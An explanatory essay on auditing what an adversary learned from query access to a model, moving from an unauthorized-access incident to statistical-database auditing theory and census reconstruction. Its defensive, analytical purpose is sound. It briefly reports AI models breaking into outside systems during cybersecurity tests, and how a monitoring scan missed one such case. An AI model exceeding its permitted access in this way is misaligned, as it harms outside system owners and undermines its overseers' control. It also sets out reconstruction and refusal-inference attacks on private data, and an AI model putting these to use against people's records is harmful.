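# Reconstructing What an Adversary Learned from Query Access to a Model

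## Unauthorized access to a model and what it can disclose

Query access to a model means being able to send it text and read its replies without having a copy of the model. Most users of large language models have only this kind of access. The model runs on the provider's computers, and the provider decides who may query it. When someone gains access without permission, the provider and anyone whose data the model could reach will want to know what the intruder learned. Keepers of statistical databases faced the same problem decades before language models existed, and much of the theory comes from their work. Here, the *adversary* is the person or group with unauthorized access, treated as one party however many accounts it uses. The *transcript* is the full sequence of queries and answers between the adversary and the model.

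### The Mythos Preview incident

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic did not release it to the general public. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the company gave access to a dozen launch partners and about 40 other organizations through a program named Project Glasswing, so that defenders would have a head start over attackers. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

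According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), one forum member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials to gain access. The group guessed the model's web address using details about Anthropic's other models that had leaked in a data breach at Mercor, a startup that makes AI training data. VKTR adds that the group tried several strategies before one worked.

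Bloomberg's source backed up the story with screenshots and a live demonstration, which is good evidence that the access was real. The evidence about what the group did with it is much weaker. The source said that the group used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says the group chose simple tasks, such as creating websites, so that Anthropic would not notice. Hart, in *Anthropic's Mythos breach was humiliating*, gives the same motive and adds that the members also just wanted to play with a new model. All of this appears to come from the group's own side, as does the claim that it could reach other unreleased Anthropic models.

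Anthropic said that it was investigating a report of "unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview through one of our third-party vendor environments", and that it had no indication that the activity extended beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. This statement covers how far the intruders got, but not how many queries they sent, what the answers contained, or whether the vendor's environment held documents that the model could read. It was also unclear when the access ended. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, wrote on 23 April that the group reportedly still had access. More than seven months later, there seem to be no published findings on any of these points.

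Some commentators inferred that other adversaries might also have had access. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random forum had got in, China already had too. Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026) raised the same possibility about Russian, North Korean and Iranian intelligence. They may be right, but nobody has produced a transcript to support these guesses. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik told Hart that Anthropic is able to "log and track model use". If so, a record of the group's queries probably exists, or did, and someone could work out from it what the group obtained.

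### How a served model answers a query

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several, and a model's vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens or more. Software joins each query to everything else the model should use for the answer: standing instructions, the conversation so far, documents from a search step, and results from tools such as a web browser. Together, these make up the *context*. The person who typed the query often sees only a small part of it.

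From the context the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*. A formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and T, the temperature, controls how often lower-scoring tokens are chosen. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.5 they are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so the highest-scoring token is chosen more often. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called *sampling*. It adds that token to the context and runs the model again to get the next one, until the answer is complete.

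The adversary normally receives the sampled tokens but not the logits. Some services also return the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, which reveals more about the model with each query. Because tokens are sampled at random, the same query can produce a different answer the second time, so an investigator who has only the queries cannot be sure of recovering what the adversary read.

Queries run on the provider's computers, so while a query is running, the provider can see the account and network address it came from, the whole context, and each token of the answer, including any intermediate reasoning that the user never sees. The provider could in principle save the logits too. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 and two bytes per logit, the logits for a 500-token answer would take up 100 megabytes, so an investigator probably won't find them.

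Some business customers have zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider does not store their queries and answers. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that combines this arrangement with automated monitoring for misuse. The monitoring might detect an intrusion as it happens, but if it raises no alarm, investigators may have no queries or answers to read afterwards. A contractor's account can create a different problem by mixing an adversary's queries with legitimate ones. In the Mythos case, both presumably arrived under the same credentials, so investigators would have to separate them before they had a transcript to analyze.

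### Four things an answer can disclose

Models can reproduce some of their training text, word for word or nearly so. This *memorized text* may include personal details, licensed books or private code. The people it concerns may have no relationship with the adversary or the provider.

A model can also disclose private material in its context without having memorized it. An assistant that has just fetched a contract to answer a question about it can copy out the contract. This risk depends more on the deployment than on the model, because the same model poses no such risk when its context contains nothing private. For Mythos, the obvious things to look for would be the contractor's test materials and instructions, if its environment supplied any to the model.

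An adversary may also want the model itself. Query access doesn't let it download the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, but it can collect answers in bulk and train another model on them to imitate the original's abilities, which is known as *distillation*. Each answer reveals little, but the information disclosed adds up over the whole transcript.

A model can also disclose knowledge that its provider wants to keep from some people, including things the model can explain or work out. The Next Web reported that, in testing, Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers and wrote working exploits for them. A new exploit need not appear in the training data or the context, and disclosing it exposes nobody's private records, but Anthropic had restricted the model to prevent this kind of disclosure.

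A single answer can fall under several of these headings. Someone who asks a coding assistant to repair a program might get back a fix that quotes a confidential design document from the context, contains a memorized stretch of licensed code, and would also serve as a training example for a rival model. An investigator therefore has to go through the same log four times, once for each heading, and finding nothing under one doesn't rule out disclosure under the others. If the Mythos group really did nothing but build websites, it probably obtained no exploits, but it would still have had samples of the model's coding.

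### What the adversary received and what the adversary learned

The transcript records the model's outputs, but an adversary may have learned more or less than they contain, because learning is a change in what the adversary knows or can do.

An adversary learns less from a model's answer if they already knew the information, if they never read the answer, or if it was false. Language models sometimes make up plausible details, and an invented password reveals nothing about the real one. The adversary learns more if they can combine the answer with information from elsewhere.

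Take a door with a four-digit code, so that there are 10,000 possibilities. An assistant with access to the building manual declines to give the code but lets slip that it is the year of the company's founding. An outsider who knows only that the company dates from somewhere between 1900 and 2025 now has 126 codes to try. A former employee who remembers the founding year has one. The two of them read the same sentence, and the person who knew more beforehand learned more from it. (This does not go on forever: someone who already had the code learned nothing.)

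The Mythos group gained access in much the same way. They had a contractor's credentials, and details of Anthropic's other models that leaked from Mercor were enough for them to find Mythos. The leaked details alone would not have let someone without credentials use it.

The transcript alone is not enough to determine how much was disclosed, so the defenders also have to make an assumption about what the adversary already knew. In the worst case, it knew everything except the secret in question. A result based on that assumption holds for any adversary, but may overstate what this one gained. The defenders can get a more realistic answer by assuming a specific background, such as that of a contractor's employee, but that answer fails if the adversary knew more than they assumed.

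### Upper bounds, demonstrated minimums and estimates

An investigation can produce three kinds of finding about how much was disclosed. An *upper bound* is a proven limit on the disclosure, under stated assumptions. A *demonstrated minimum* is what the defender has shown can be recovered from the transcript, so at least that much was disclosed. An *estimate* is a judgment of the likely amount, which could be too high or too low.

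Suppose a customer-service assistant can search a file of 1,000 customer records, and an adversary used it for a week. The log shows that the search step put 40 records into the context during the adversary's sessions. Twelve of them appear in full in the answers, so the demonstrated minimum is 12 records. The upper bound is 40, provided that the log is complete and the model had no other route to the file, such as having trained on it. After reading the paraphrases and partial details in the remaining answers, an analyst might estimate that the adversary obtained about 20 records in usable form.

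A single missing session invalidates the upper bound, because its answers could have drawn on any of the other 960 records, but the minimum of twelve still holds. That minimum can rise without new evidence if someone finds a better way to extract records from the same answers. The estimate can be too high or too low.

The number of incidents a review finds is a minimum, but it is easily mistaken for an upper bound. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates this with a different kind of incident, in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three such incidents, which the company disclosed on 30 July. In August, while preparing material for the evaluation group METR, Anthropic came across a set of transcripts the scan had missed and found a fourth incident among them.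 The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. That search found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

The earlier count of three was therefore a demonstrated minimum. The later result is much closer to an upper bound, but it depends on the first pass having flagged everything that mattered, since about 98 percent of the transcripts never got a second look. Anthropic's April statement that there was "no indication" of wider activity involving Mythos provided neither a minimum nor an upper bound. Such a statement sets an upper bound only when the investigators also say which records they had and how thoroughly they searched them, and they could hardly have done so a day after the first press report.

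The finding defenders need depends on the decision they are making. A demonstrated minimum is enough to notify someone that an adversary has their record, or to warn a software maintainer that the adversary has an exploit for their product, and there is no reason to wait for the rest of the analysis. A decision not to notify is harder to justify because it requires an upper bound. In the example above, that bound allows the company to leave out the 960 customers whose records never entered the context. For the 28 customers between the minimum and the upper bound, the company will have to estimate whether the adversary has their records or notify them as a precaution.

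Defenders should almost always use the upper bound on what was disclosed when dealing with passwords and access keys, because replacing them is cheap. If a replacement costs $100 in staff time and misuse of a live key would cost $1,000,000, replacement is worthwhile whenever the chance of exposure is above 1 in 10,000. Failing to find the key in the model's answers does not lower the chance that far, so defenders should replace every key they cannot rule out.

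An estimate is usually the best available measure of what a competitor gained. An upper bound tends to be too loose to help, since it is hard to prove that a large transcript could not have been used to train another model to do most of what the first one does. A lower bound may show that some copying was possible without indicating much about its commercial value. The provider wants to know roughly how many months of work, or how much computing, the transcript saved the competitor, and it will have to accept a wide range.

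## Checking a query log after the fact: offline auditing and reconstruction

A statistical database holds records about individuals, but its users may ask only about groups. *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases* (Jonsson and Krokhin, 2008) gives the example of a table of names, ages and salaries. The names and ages are public, and users may ask for the total salary of everyone in some age range, but they must not learn any one person's salary. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton use a census as their example in *Secure Databases*.

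*Offline auditing* means checking a finished log of queries and answers to decide whether the answers revealed protected information. In *Query Auditing*, Shmatikov contrasts this with online auditing, which checks each query before answering it and so can prevent a breach. An offline auditor can only detect a breach after it has happened, but has the whole log and usually the true records as well.

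### Finding one value from several totals

Refusing queries about small groups doesn't protect individuals, as Adam and Wortmann (1989) explain in a survey of database protections. Suppose a hospital database refuses any query that covers fewer than ten patients, and a questioner wants to know whether a certain patient, a 42-year-old man who works for a company called ABC, has schizophrenia. The questioner first asks how many patients are women, and gets 147. The questioner then asks how many are either women or 42-year-old men at ABC, and gets 148, so there is exactly one such man. The last query asks how many are either women or 42-year-old men at ABC with schizophrenia. If the answer is 148, he has schizophrenia, and if it is 147, he does not. The database answers all three queries because each covers at least 147 patients.

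Limiting the overlap between groups does little better. Dobkin and colleagues proved that if each group must have at least K members and no two groups may share more than r, a questioner needs at least 1 + (K − 1)/r queries to find someone's value. With K = 100 and r = 10, the guarantee covers only the first 10 queries.

The trouble is that answers combine. Take three employees with salaries x1, x2 and x3, in thousands of dollars, and a log with three answers:

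x1 + x2 = 110

x2 + x3 = 130

x1 + x3 = 120

None of these reveals a salary on its own. But adding the first and third and subtracting the second leaves 2·x1 = 100, so the first employee earns 50. The other two earn 60 and 70.

For a longer log it helps to write the queries as a matrix. Each query becomes a row with one entry per person, 1 if the query covers that person and 0 if it does not. With the rows stacked into a matrix A, the confidential values in a column x and the answers in a column b, the whole log is

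A x = b

The answers determine person k's value if and only if the unit vector e_k lies in the *row space* of A, which is the set of all linear combinations of A's rows. The vector e_k has a 1 in position k and 0 everywhere else.

If e_k is in the row space, some combination of the rows equals e_k, and the same combination of the answers gives x_k. In the example, half the first row, minus half the second, plus half the third is (1, 0, 0), and the same combination of the answers is 55 − 65 + 60 = 50. If e_k is not in the row space, then by linear algebra there is a way to change the values that alters x_k but leaves every total the same. If the log held only the first two answers, for instance, one could raise x1 and x3 by any amount and lower x2 by the same amount without changing either total, so the questioner could not tell which values were the true ones.

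The number of queries is a poor substitute for this test. If four people sit in a ring and the total for each neighboring pair is released, the four totals reveal nobody's value, because raising the first and third values and lowering the second and fourth by the same amount leaves every total unchanged. With five people in the ring, the five totals reveal everyone's value.

The test does not use the answers b. As long as the confidential values could be any numbers, an investigator who has lost the answers can still work out whose values they revealed.

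But the result depends heavily on what the questioner already knew. If the second employee asked the first query, she knows her own salary and can subtract it from 110. An auditor can allow for this by adding the row (0, 1, 0) to the matrix, as though the database had returned x2. But the auditor has to think of doing this, which is partly why Adam and Wortmann rate the protection from auditing as low. They also note that limits on overlap fail when several users cooperate. An audit that treats each account separately fails for the same reason, so the investigator should merge the logs of all the accounts the adversary used before testing.

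### Audit Expert

Chin and Ozsoyoglu (1982), in *Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases*, turned this test into a practical method called Audit Expert. It applies row operations to the matrix, the steps used to solve simultaneous equations by hand, until each remaining row starts with a 1 in a column where all the other rows have 0. A revealed value then appears as a row with only one nonzero entry.

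In the salary example, subtracting the first row from the third gives (0, −1, 1). Adding the second row gives (0, 0, 2), and halving that gives (0, 0, 1), so the answers in the log determine the third salary. Subtracting this new row from the second leaves (0, 1, 0), and one more step produces (1, 0, 0).

Audit Expert can discard any query that is a combination of earlier ones, because it gives the questioner no new information. With n people in the database, at most n rows can be independent, so Audit Expert never needs to keep more than n rows, even after millions of queries. Checking a new query against them takes on the order of n² steps, so checking a log of m queries takes on the order of m·n². For 1,000 people, that is about a million steps per query, which a modern computer does almost instantly. For 300 million people, it is about 9 × 10^16 steps per query. Adam and Wortmann considered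 the method suited only to small databases.

Adam and Wortmann describe a faster version for queries that each cover an unbroken range, such as everyone between two ages. It needs only about n steps per query until the log holds n queries. Chin and Ozsoyoglu also found that checking a set of queries together is more efficient than checking them one at a time, which suits an investigator who has the complete log from the start. *Towards a Practical Auditing Method for the Prevention of Statistical Database Compromise* similarly reports that running Audit Expert in a static mode, on a fixed set of queries, takes much less time and storage, making the method usable on large databases.

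### Why known ranges break the test

Audit Expert assumes that a confidential value could be any number. With yes/no data, the investigator needs the answers as well as the queries. Suppose a database records 1 for each person who has a disease and 0 for each person who doesn't, and a query for the sum over three people returns 3. The answer reveals that all three have the disease, but the test does not detect this because the row space of the query matrix, whose only row is (1, 1, 1), contains no unit vector. The matrix would be the same if the answer were 2, which would not reveal any one person's value.

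The effect can be harder to see. Shmatikov gives a log with four yes/no values:

x + y + w = 1

y + z = 1

x + z = 1

This system has infinitely many solutions over the real numbers, but only one if each variable must be 0 or 1. If z were 0, x and y would both have to be 1 and w would have to be −1, which isn't allowed. So z is 1, x and y are 0, and w is 1.

Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan (2000) studied how hard it is to audit sums of yes/no (Boolean) values and found the general problem coNP-hard, so no known method is sure to finish in a reasonable time on every large log. An auditor can show that a log does not determine someone's value by producing two sets of records that fit all the answers and differ on that person. Showing that the log does determine the value means ruling out every alternative, and with 300 people there are 2^300 sets of records to consider.

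Jonsson and Krokhin derive the hardness from a puzzle known as 1-in-3-SAT, which gives many groups of three yes/no variables and asks whether they can be set so that every group contains exactly one yes. The puzzle is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. A small change makes their argument apply to a database that always answers truthfully. The same extra person, u, is added to every group, and every query returns 1. These answers are always consistent with u being a yes and everyone else being a no. They are consistent with u being a no only if the other variables solve the original puzzle, so the log reveals u's value exactly when the puzzle has no solution. Anyone who could audit all such logs quickly could therefore quickly tell whether the puzzle has a solution.

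Kleinberg and colleagues also found an efficient algorithm for the special case where people are ordered by one attribute, such as age, and each query covers an unbroken range. *Auditing Interval-Based Inference*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, proves that when the 1s in every row are next to each other, the corner points of the set of possible solutions are all whole numbers. So an auditor can drop the requirement that values be whole and use linear programming, a fast standard method for finding the largest or smallest value that linear constraints allow. The problem becomes hard again if queries may select on two attributes at once, such as age and income.

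For other logs, Shmatikov describes a test from the same work that takes little computation. It checks whether each person whose value is yes has a counterpart whose value is no and who appears in exactly the same queries, and vice versa. Swapping the values of two such people would leave every answer unchanged, so the log can't reveal which of them has which value. If everybody has a counterpart, the log determines nobody's value; otherwise, the test is inconclusive. The test requires the true records, which a defender normally has.

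A problem that is hard in general may still be easy to solve for a particular log. Li and colleagues note that practical methods for problems of this kind have long existed, and the census reconstruction described below solved millions of them.

### Partial disclosure

So far a log has counted as a breach only if it determines somebody's value exactly, which is *full disclosure*. This is a weak standard of protection, because a log that places a salary between $50,000 and $50,001 would pass. In *partial disclosure*, the answers narrow down a value, or make some possibilities much more likely, without revealing it exactly.

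Li and colleagues illustrate this with a company that sells three models of a product. One query shows that models A and C together sold 200 units, and another that A and B together sold 4,200. Audit Expert does not flag either query, because the answers, alone or combined, don't determine any one model's exact sales. But sales can't be negative, so A sold at most 200 and B sold between 4,000 and 4,200. A competitor who guesses any number in that range for B's sales is off by at most 5 percent.

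To compute such ranges, an auditor finds the smallest and largest x_k for each person k that satisfy A x = b and the known limits on the values, and counts a disclosure if the gap is below a chosen tolerance. If the values can be fractions, the auditor finds each end of the range by solving one linear program. Every value in the range fits the log, so nobody can narrow it without outside knowledge. This takes much more computation than the test for full disclosure. The number of steps grows as m·n^5.5 with the algorithm that Li and colleagues considered, compared with m·n² for Audit Expert. When the values must be whole numbers, the problem is NP-hard.

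For values that come from a short list, Jonsson and Krokhin instead ask whether the log narrows a person's value down to at most K possibilities, where K = 1 means full disclosure.

Neither version helps much with a yes/no value, because the log either determines it or leaves it open. If the log shows that 99 of the 100 people in a group have a disease, it doesn't determine anyone's status, but an outsider can infer that each of them probably has it. Whether this should count as a disclosure about a particular person depends on what the outsider could have concluded without that person's record. Much of the argument about the census was about this question.

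### How much noise fails to help

A database could also add small errors to its answers. In *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (2003), Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that small errors give very little protection once there are enough answers. In their setting, each of n people has a secret value of 0 or 1, and the questioner can ask for the total over any group. Each answer may be wrong by up to E.

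Suppose first that the questioner asks about every possible group. By the theorem, the questioner can then get all but at most 4E of the values right. The questioner picks any set of 0s and 1s whose totals are within E of all the answers. At least one such set exists, because the true values qualify. The people wrongly marked 1 have a true total of 0, so the database's answer for that group was at most E. The questioner's total for the group equals its size and is also within E of the answer, so the group has at most 2E members. The same reasoning applies to the people wrongly marked 0. With 10,000 people and errors of up to 100, the questioner gets at least 9,600 values right.

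That attack needs 2^n queries, which is infeasible for any sizable database. Dinur and Nissim's second attack needs only about n·(log n)² queries about random groups, and an ordinary computer can carry it out. It requires smaller errors than the first, but if they are well below the square root of n, the questioner still recovers nearly everything.

Random groups quickly rule out wrong guesses. Suppose again that there are 10,000 people, and that a guess is wrong about 400 of them. In a random group that includes each person with probability one half, the guessed total and the true total typically differ by about 10, which is half the square root of 400. If every answer is within 4 of the truth, any difference above 8 rules the guess out, and more than a third of random groups produce one. After 20,000 groups, the chance that this guess still fits all the answers is below (2/3)^20,000. That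 is small enough that, even among 2^10,000 possible guesses, almost certainly none with 400 or more errors fits. Any set of values that fits all the answers is therefore more than 96 percent right. To find such a set without trying every guess, Dinur and Nissim let the values lie anywhere between 0 and 1, solved a linear program, and rounded the result.

An investigator reviewing a log therefore can't rule out a leak just because each answer was slightly inaccurate. The investigator has to judge the amount of error against the number of answers, as is done in differential privacy, a later approach.

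*Reconstruction* means recovering hidden records by solving for values that fit the released answers. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* distinguishes it from tracing, which aims only to find out whether a given person is in the data. The theorem assumes the questioner knows exactly who is in each group, which is often unrealistic. *Anonymization*, a review of privacy methods, makes this criticism of later work that extended the attack to more natural statistics, where the attacker must know everything in every record except one sensitive attribute. The review found only one documented success against real published statistics, the US Census Bureau's attack on its own tables.

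### Reconstructing the 2010 Census

The Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 Census. Many were for single census blocks, its smallest areas, some of which have only one resident. Before publishing, it swapped some unusual households with households elsewhere to protect them. It considered swapping enough protection for tables but not for individual records. It released only a 10 percent sample of those records and identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people.

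Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, tested whether individual records could be reconstructed from the census tables. They used 34 of the 180 sets of tables, which contained about 5 billion independent statistics on where people lived and their sex, age, race and ethnicity. They wrote these statistics as equations with whole-number unknowns, much like A x = b, and used commercial software to find a solution for every block in the country.

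Some census blocks can be reconstructed without software. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident. One table gives this person's race as white, a second shows a man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows that he was not Hispanic. Anyone can combine the tables to get the full description, which no single table contains. A block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents, and only one set of records fits its tables as well.

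Software will return a solution even when thousands of others would fit equally well. Abowd and colleagues therefore calculated, for each block, the largest share of records on which any two solutions could differ. In 70 percent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, that share was zero, so only one solution was possible. Across the country, at most 20.1 percent of the reconstructed records could be wrong. The calculation uses only public tables, so an outsider could also do it and learn which blocks were certain.

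These results treat age as one of 38 groups, with single years up to 21 and mostly five-year ranges after that, because the block tables give no more detail. Within those groups, the tables determine everyone's sex and age, leaving only race and ethnicity uncertain. Using more tables removes some of that uncertainty. An earlier version with 32 sets of tables had determined the records of 83 million people, and the last two sets added 14 million.

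The Bureau could also compare the reconstruction with the original census responses. It matched 91.9 percent of records when age was in groups and 46.6 percent when age had to be exact. The Bureau's first attempt gave 46.48 percent for exact matches and 70.98 percent with age allowed to be off by a year, and these figures are still cited. They measure how many of the reconstructed records, which had no names, agreed with real ones. *Equitable differential privacy* wrongly describes them as shares of the population that the Bureau re-identified.

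The Bureau's *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) accepts that reconstruction is not in itself a disclosure. Abowd and colleagues attached names by matching the reconstructed records to outside files on block, sex and age, then took race and ethnicity from the reconstructed records. Using commercial data bought around 2010, they matched 166 million people, 68 million (41.2 percent) of them correctly. The commercial files were often wrong or out of date, so they repeated the test with names, addresses, sexes and ages from the census itself, to represent a very well-informed outsider. This gave 268 million matches, 77.9 percent of them correct.

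### The dispute over the census results

Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each would attach different identities to the records. The Bureau had based its claims on just one of them. It was reasonable to ask for proof, and the calculation of how far reconstructions can differ largely provides it. When ages are grouped, only one reconstruction is possible for 97 million people. The objection still holds for exact ages above 21, and for race and ethnicity in many of the remaining blocks.

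Another objection was that the attack did no better than guessing. Ruggles and Van Riper, among others, pointed out that neighbors tend to resemble one another, so anyone can do well by assuming that a person belongs to the largest racial and ethnic group on their block. Abowd and colleagues tested this and found that the critics were right about the overall figures. With the commercial data, this guess was correct for 45.9 percent of matches, a higher share than the reconstruction got right.

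They replied that the overall figures are the wrong ones to look at. About 97 percent of the people of Lincoln County, West Virginia, are white, so an outsider who guesses that a resident is white will probably be right, even if that resident never filled in a census form. Protecting the resident's record would not prevent such a guess. The harm lies in what outsiders can infer only because a person's answers went into the tables.

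To isolate this, Abowd and colleagues looked at people who differed from the most common race and ethnicity on their block, were the only resident of their sex and age group there, and lived on a block with only one solution. The table gives the share of matches for which each method was right, using the high-quality identifying data.

| Method | All matched people | People unlike their neighbors, in uniquely solved blocks |
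|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed records | 77.9% | 95.2% |
| Most common answer on the block | 76.6% | 2.5% |
| Random guess in proportion to the block | 66.3% | 20.2% |

With the commercial data, the reconstruction was right for 95.4 percent of matches in this group. Guessing works badly for these people, so the accuracy must come from their own census answers. I don't think any critic has explained this result away.

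The paper's abstract gives figures of 3.4 million such people and 95 percent accuracy, but the 95 percent applies only to those the attack matched. Of the 3.4 million, it matched 2.4 million and was right about 2.3 million, or roughly two thirds of the group. The attack presumably missed the rest because swapping had moved their records to another block.

*Escalation of Commitment* (2024) also relies on swapping to criticize the Bureau's whole case. It argues that the tables came only from data the Bureau had already protected, so a perfect reconstruction recovers the protected file and leaves vulnerable people protected. This is partly right, because on blocks with fewer than ten residents only 74 percent of the swapped records agree with the original responses. An outsider who is certain of having the swapped record may still be wrong about the person. But the two files agree for 96.4 percent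 of records nationally, and the 95 percent figure comes from a comparison with the original responses, so swapping left most vulnerable people exposed.

*Escalation of Commitment* also finds a logical fallacy in how the Bureau confirmed its matches, which was to check them against confidential responses that a real outsider doesn't have. Abowd and colleagues answer that an outsider could check a small sample by survey or rely on the accuracy figures the Bureau has now published. The objection hardly matters to a defender investigating a breach, who has the true records and wants to know what the adversary could have got right, whether or not the adversary could be sure of it.

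A history of census confidentiality, *It's None of Their Damn Business*, notes that there is no documented case of an outsider using decennial census data to reveal an identified person's responses. This is good evidence that such attacks have not been common, but weaker evidence that nobody has carried one out, since someone who did so for private purposes would have no reason to announce it. It also doesn't contradict the Bureau's finding, which concerns what the tables made possible. Race and ethnicity were only a test case. Abowd and colleagues say that other tables could expose more sensitive facts, such as whether a couple is same-sex or a child is adopted, though they did not attempt this.

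For 2020 the Bureau switched to a system based on differential privacy. When Abowd and colleagues ran that system on the 2010 data and repeated the attack, its accuracy for the vulnerable group fell to about 22 percent, close to random guessing. Swapping half of all households would still have left the attack's accuracy for that group above 76 percent.

### From totals to text

The same approach of keeping a log and solving for the secrets that fit it can work on a language model's transcript when the answers contain figures from a known source. Suppose an assistant can look up payroll totals, and an adversary gets it to state the three totals from the salary example. The investigator can then solve the same three equations for the salaries. If the assistant rounds, so that each total could be off by up to 5, the equations become ranges, and the first salary lies between 42.5 and 57.5. The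 investigator can also use the exact database queries that a model issues through its tools, and the exact logits if the service returns them.

Most answers do not supply a correct equation. If the assistant invents a total, the equation is false, and solving it gives a precise but wrong salary. If it writes that one employee is "among the better paid", an investigator might turn this into a rough lower limit on that employee's salary, but only by deciding what the phrase means. If it says that the department had a difficult year for pay, the investigator has no obvious constraint to write down, though a colleague might learn something from the remark.

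Random sampling causes a deeper problem for tests of full disclosure, which work by ruling out values that could not have produced the answers. A language model's softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so almost no answer is impossible unless the service cuts off the least likely tokens. Suppose the context contains the door code 1987 and the assistant replies that the code is 1987. It could have given the same reply, however rarely, if the context had contained 2004 instead. Strictly speaking, the reply is consistent with all 10,000 possible codes, so the test would report no full disclosure even though the transcript contains the secret word for word.

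The investigator has to compare probabilities instead. If the reply had a 90 percent chance with 1987 in the context and a one-in-a-million chance with any other code, an adversary who began with no idea of the code can be about 99 percent sure that it is 1987. An investigator can estimate these probabilities by rerunning the logged query with different codes in the context. That is feasible for 10,000 door codes, but a confidential contract has far too many possible versions to try.

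## Refusing queries as they arrive: online auditing

An online auditor has to decide whether to answer each query as it arrives. It can't safely do this by adding the query and its true answer to the log, running an offline test, and refusing if the test finds a disclosure. Those refusals depend on the true answers, so a questioner who sees them can learn something about the answers being withheld.

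### What a refusal gives away

Suppose a database holds five people's salaries, x1 to x5, in tens of thousands of dollars. The questioner asks for the highest of the five and gets 10, which doesn't reveal who earns it. The questioner then asks for the highest of x1 to x4. If one of those four is 10, the answer is 10 again and doesn't reveal which one. If none of them is, the answer is below 10 and reveals that x5 is 10. An auditor that uses the offline test therefore refuses only when x5 alone is 10, so the refusal also reveals x5.

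A questioner can do this to a whole database. Kenthapadi (2006) writes in a doctoral thesis that earlier work had overlooked the problem, and that an attacker could use some of the proposed auditors to compromise a large fraction of the people in the data. For example, with 10,000 people who all have different salaries, a questioner can divide them into groups of four and ask for the highest salary in each group. The questioner then leaves out one person at random from each group and asks again. One time in four, that person is the top earner and the auditor refuses. If the auditor answers, the questioner also leaves out a second person and asks about the remaining two, which the auditor refuses one time in three. These refusals identify the top earner in about half of the groups, so the questioner learns about 1,250 exact salaries, even though every answer passed the auditor's test.

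Some refusals reveal several values at once. Shmatikov gives an example from Kobbi Nissim in which the auditor discloses that three values add up to 15, then refuses to give the highest. If the highest were 7, the other two would add up to 8, and nobody could tell who had which value. The answer would reveal who has which value only if all three values are 5, so the refusal reveals all three.

A refusal can also cause a breach later, when the questioner combines it with the answer to another query. In another of Nissim's examples, the values lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor counts it as a breach if the answers confine one of them to a range of width 1. The auditor refuses to give d1 + d2. That total must therefore be at most 1 or at least 199, so the two values are both near 0 or both near 100. The questioner next asks for d2 + d3 and gets 50. Alone, this answer allows d2 to be anything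 from 0 to 50, but combined with the refusal it means that d1 and d2 are both between 0 and 1 and that d3 is between 49 and 50. An auditor that logs only answered queries misses this breach.

### Deciding without the true answer

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed in *Denials leak information* (2014; conference version 2005) that an auditor should decide whether to answer a new query using only what the questioner already knows, which is that query and the earlier queries and answers. They call such an auditor *simulatable* because the questioner could run a copy of it and predict every refusal. The refusals therefore reveal nothing about the data.

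The auditor refuses a query if any answer consistent with the earlier ones would reveal a value. In the salary example, the highest of x1 to x4 could be 10 or lower, and a lower answer would reveal that x5 is 10. So the auditor refuses, whatever the salaries are. It would give the highest of x1 to x3, because an answer below 10 would leave two people who might earn 10. This rule also makes the auditor refuse when the true answer is 10 and would have been harmless.

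For maximum queries, the auditor can account for every possible answer by testing a limited number of candidates. A person's value can't be higher than the smallest answer among the queries that include that person. At least one person in each query must have a value equal to its answer, and if only one person can, that person's value is determined. Shmatikov credits Kleinberg and colleagues with the proof that a log of maximum queries determines a value in no other way. Whether a new answer would determine someone's value depends only on whether it is above, below or equal to each earlier answer. The auditor therefore needs to try only the earlier answers, one value between each neighboring pair, one below the lowest and one above the highest. After 20 different answers, that makes 41 candidates. Kenthapadi and colleagues showed that simulatable auditing works for maximum queries under the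 exact definition of compromise, which counts only values that the answers fully determine.

If the values could be any numbers, the row-space test for totals is already simulatable because it doesn't use the answers. This no longer holds when the values have known limits. With yes/no data, every total has a possible answer that would reveal everyone in the group, so a simulatable auditor that refuses in all such cases would never answer anything.

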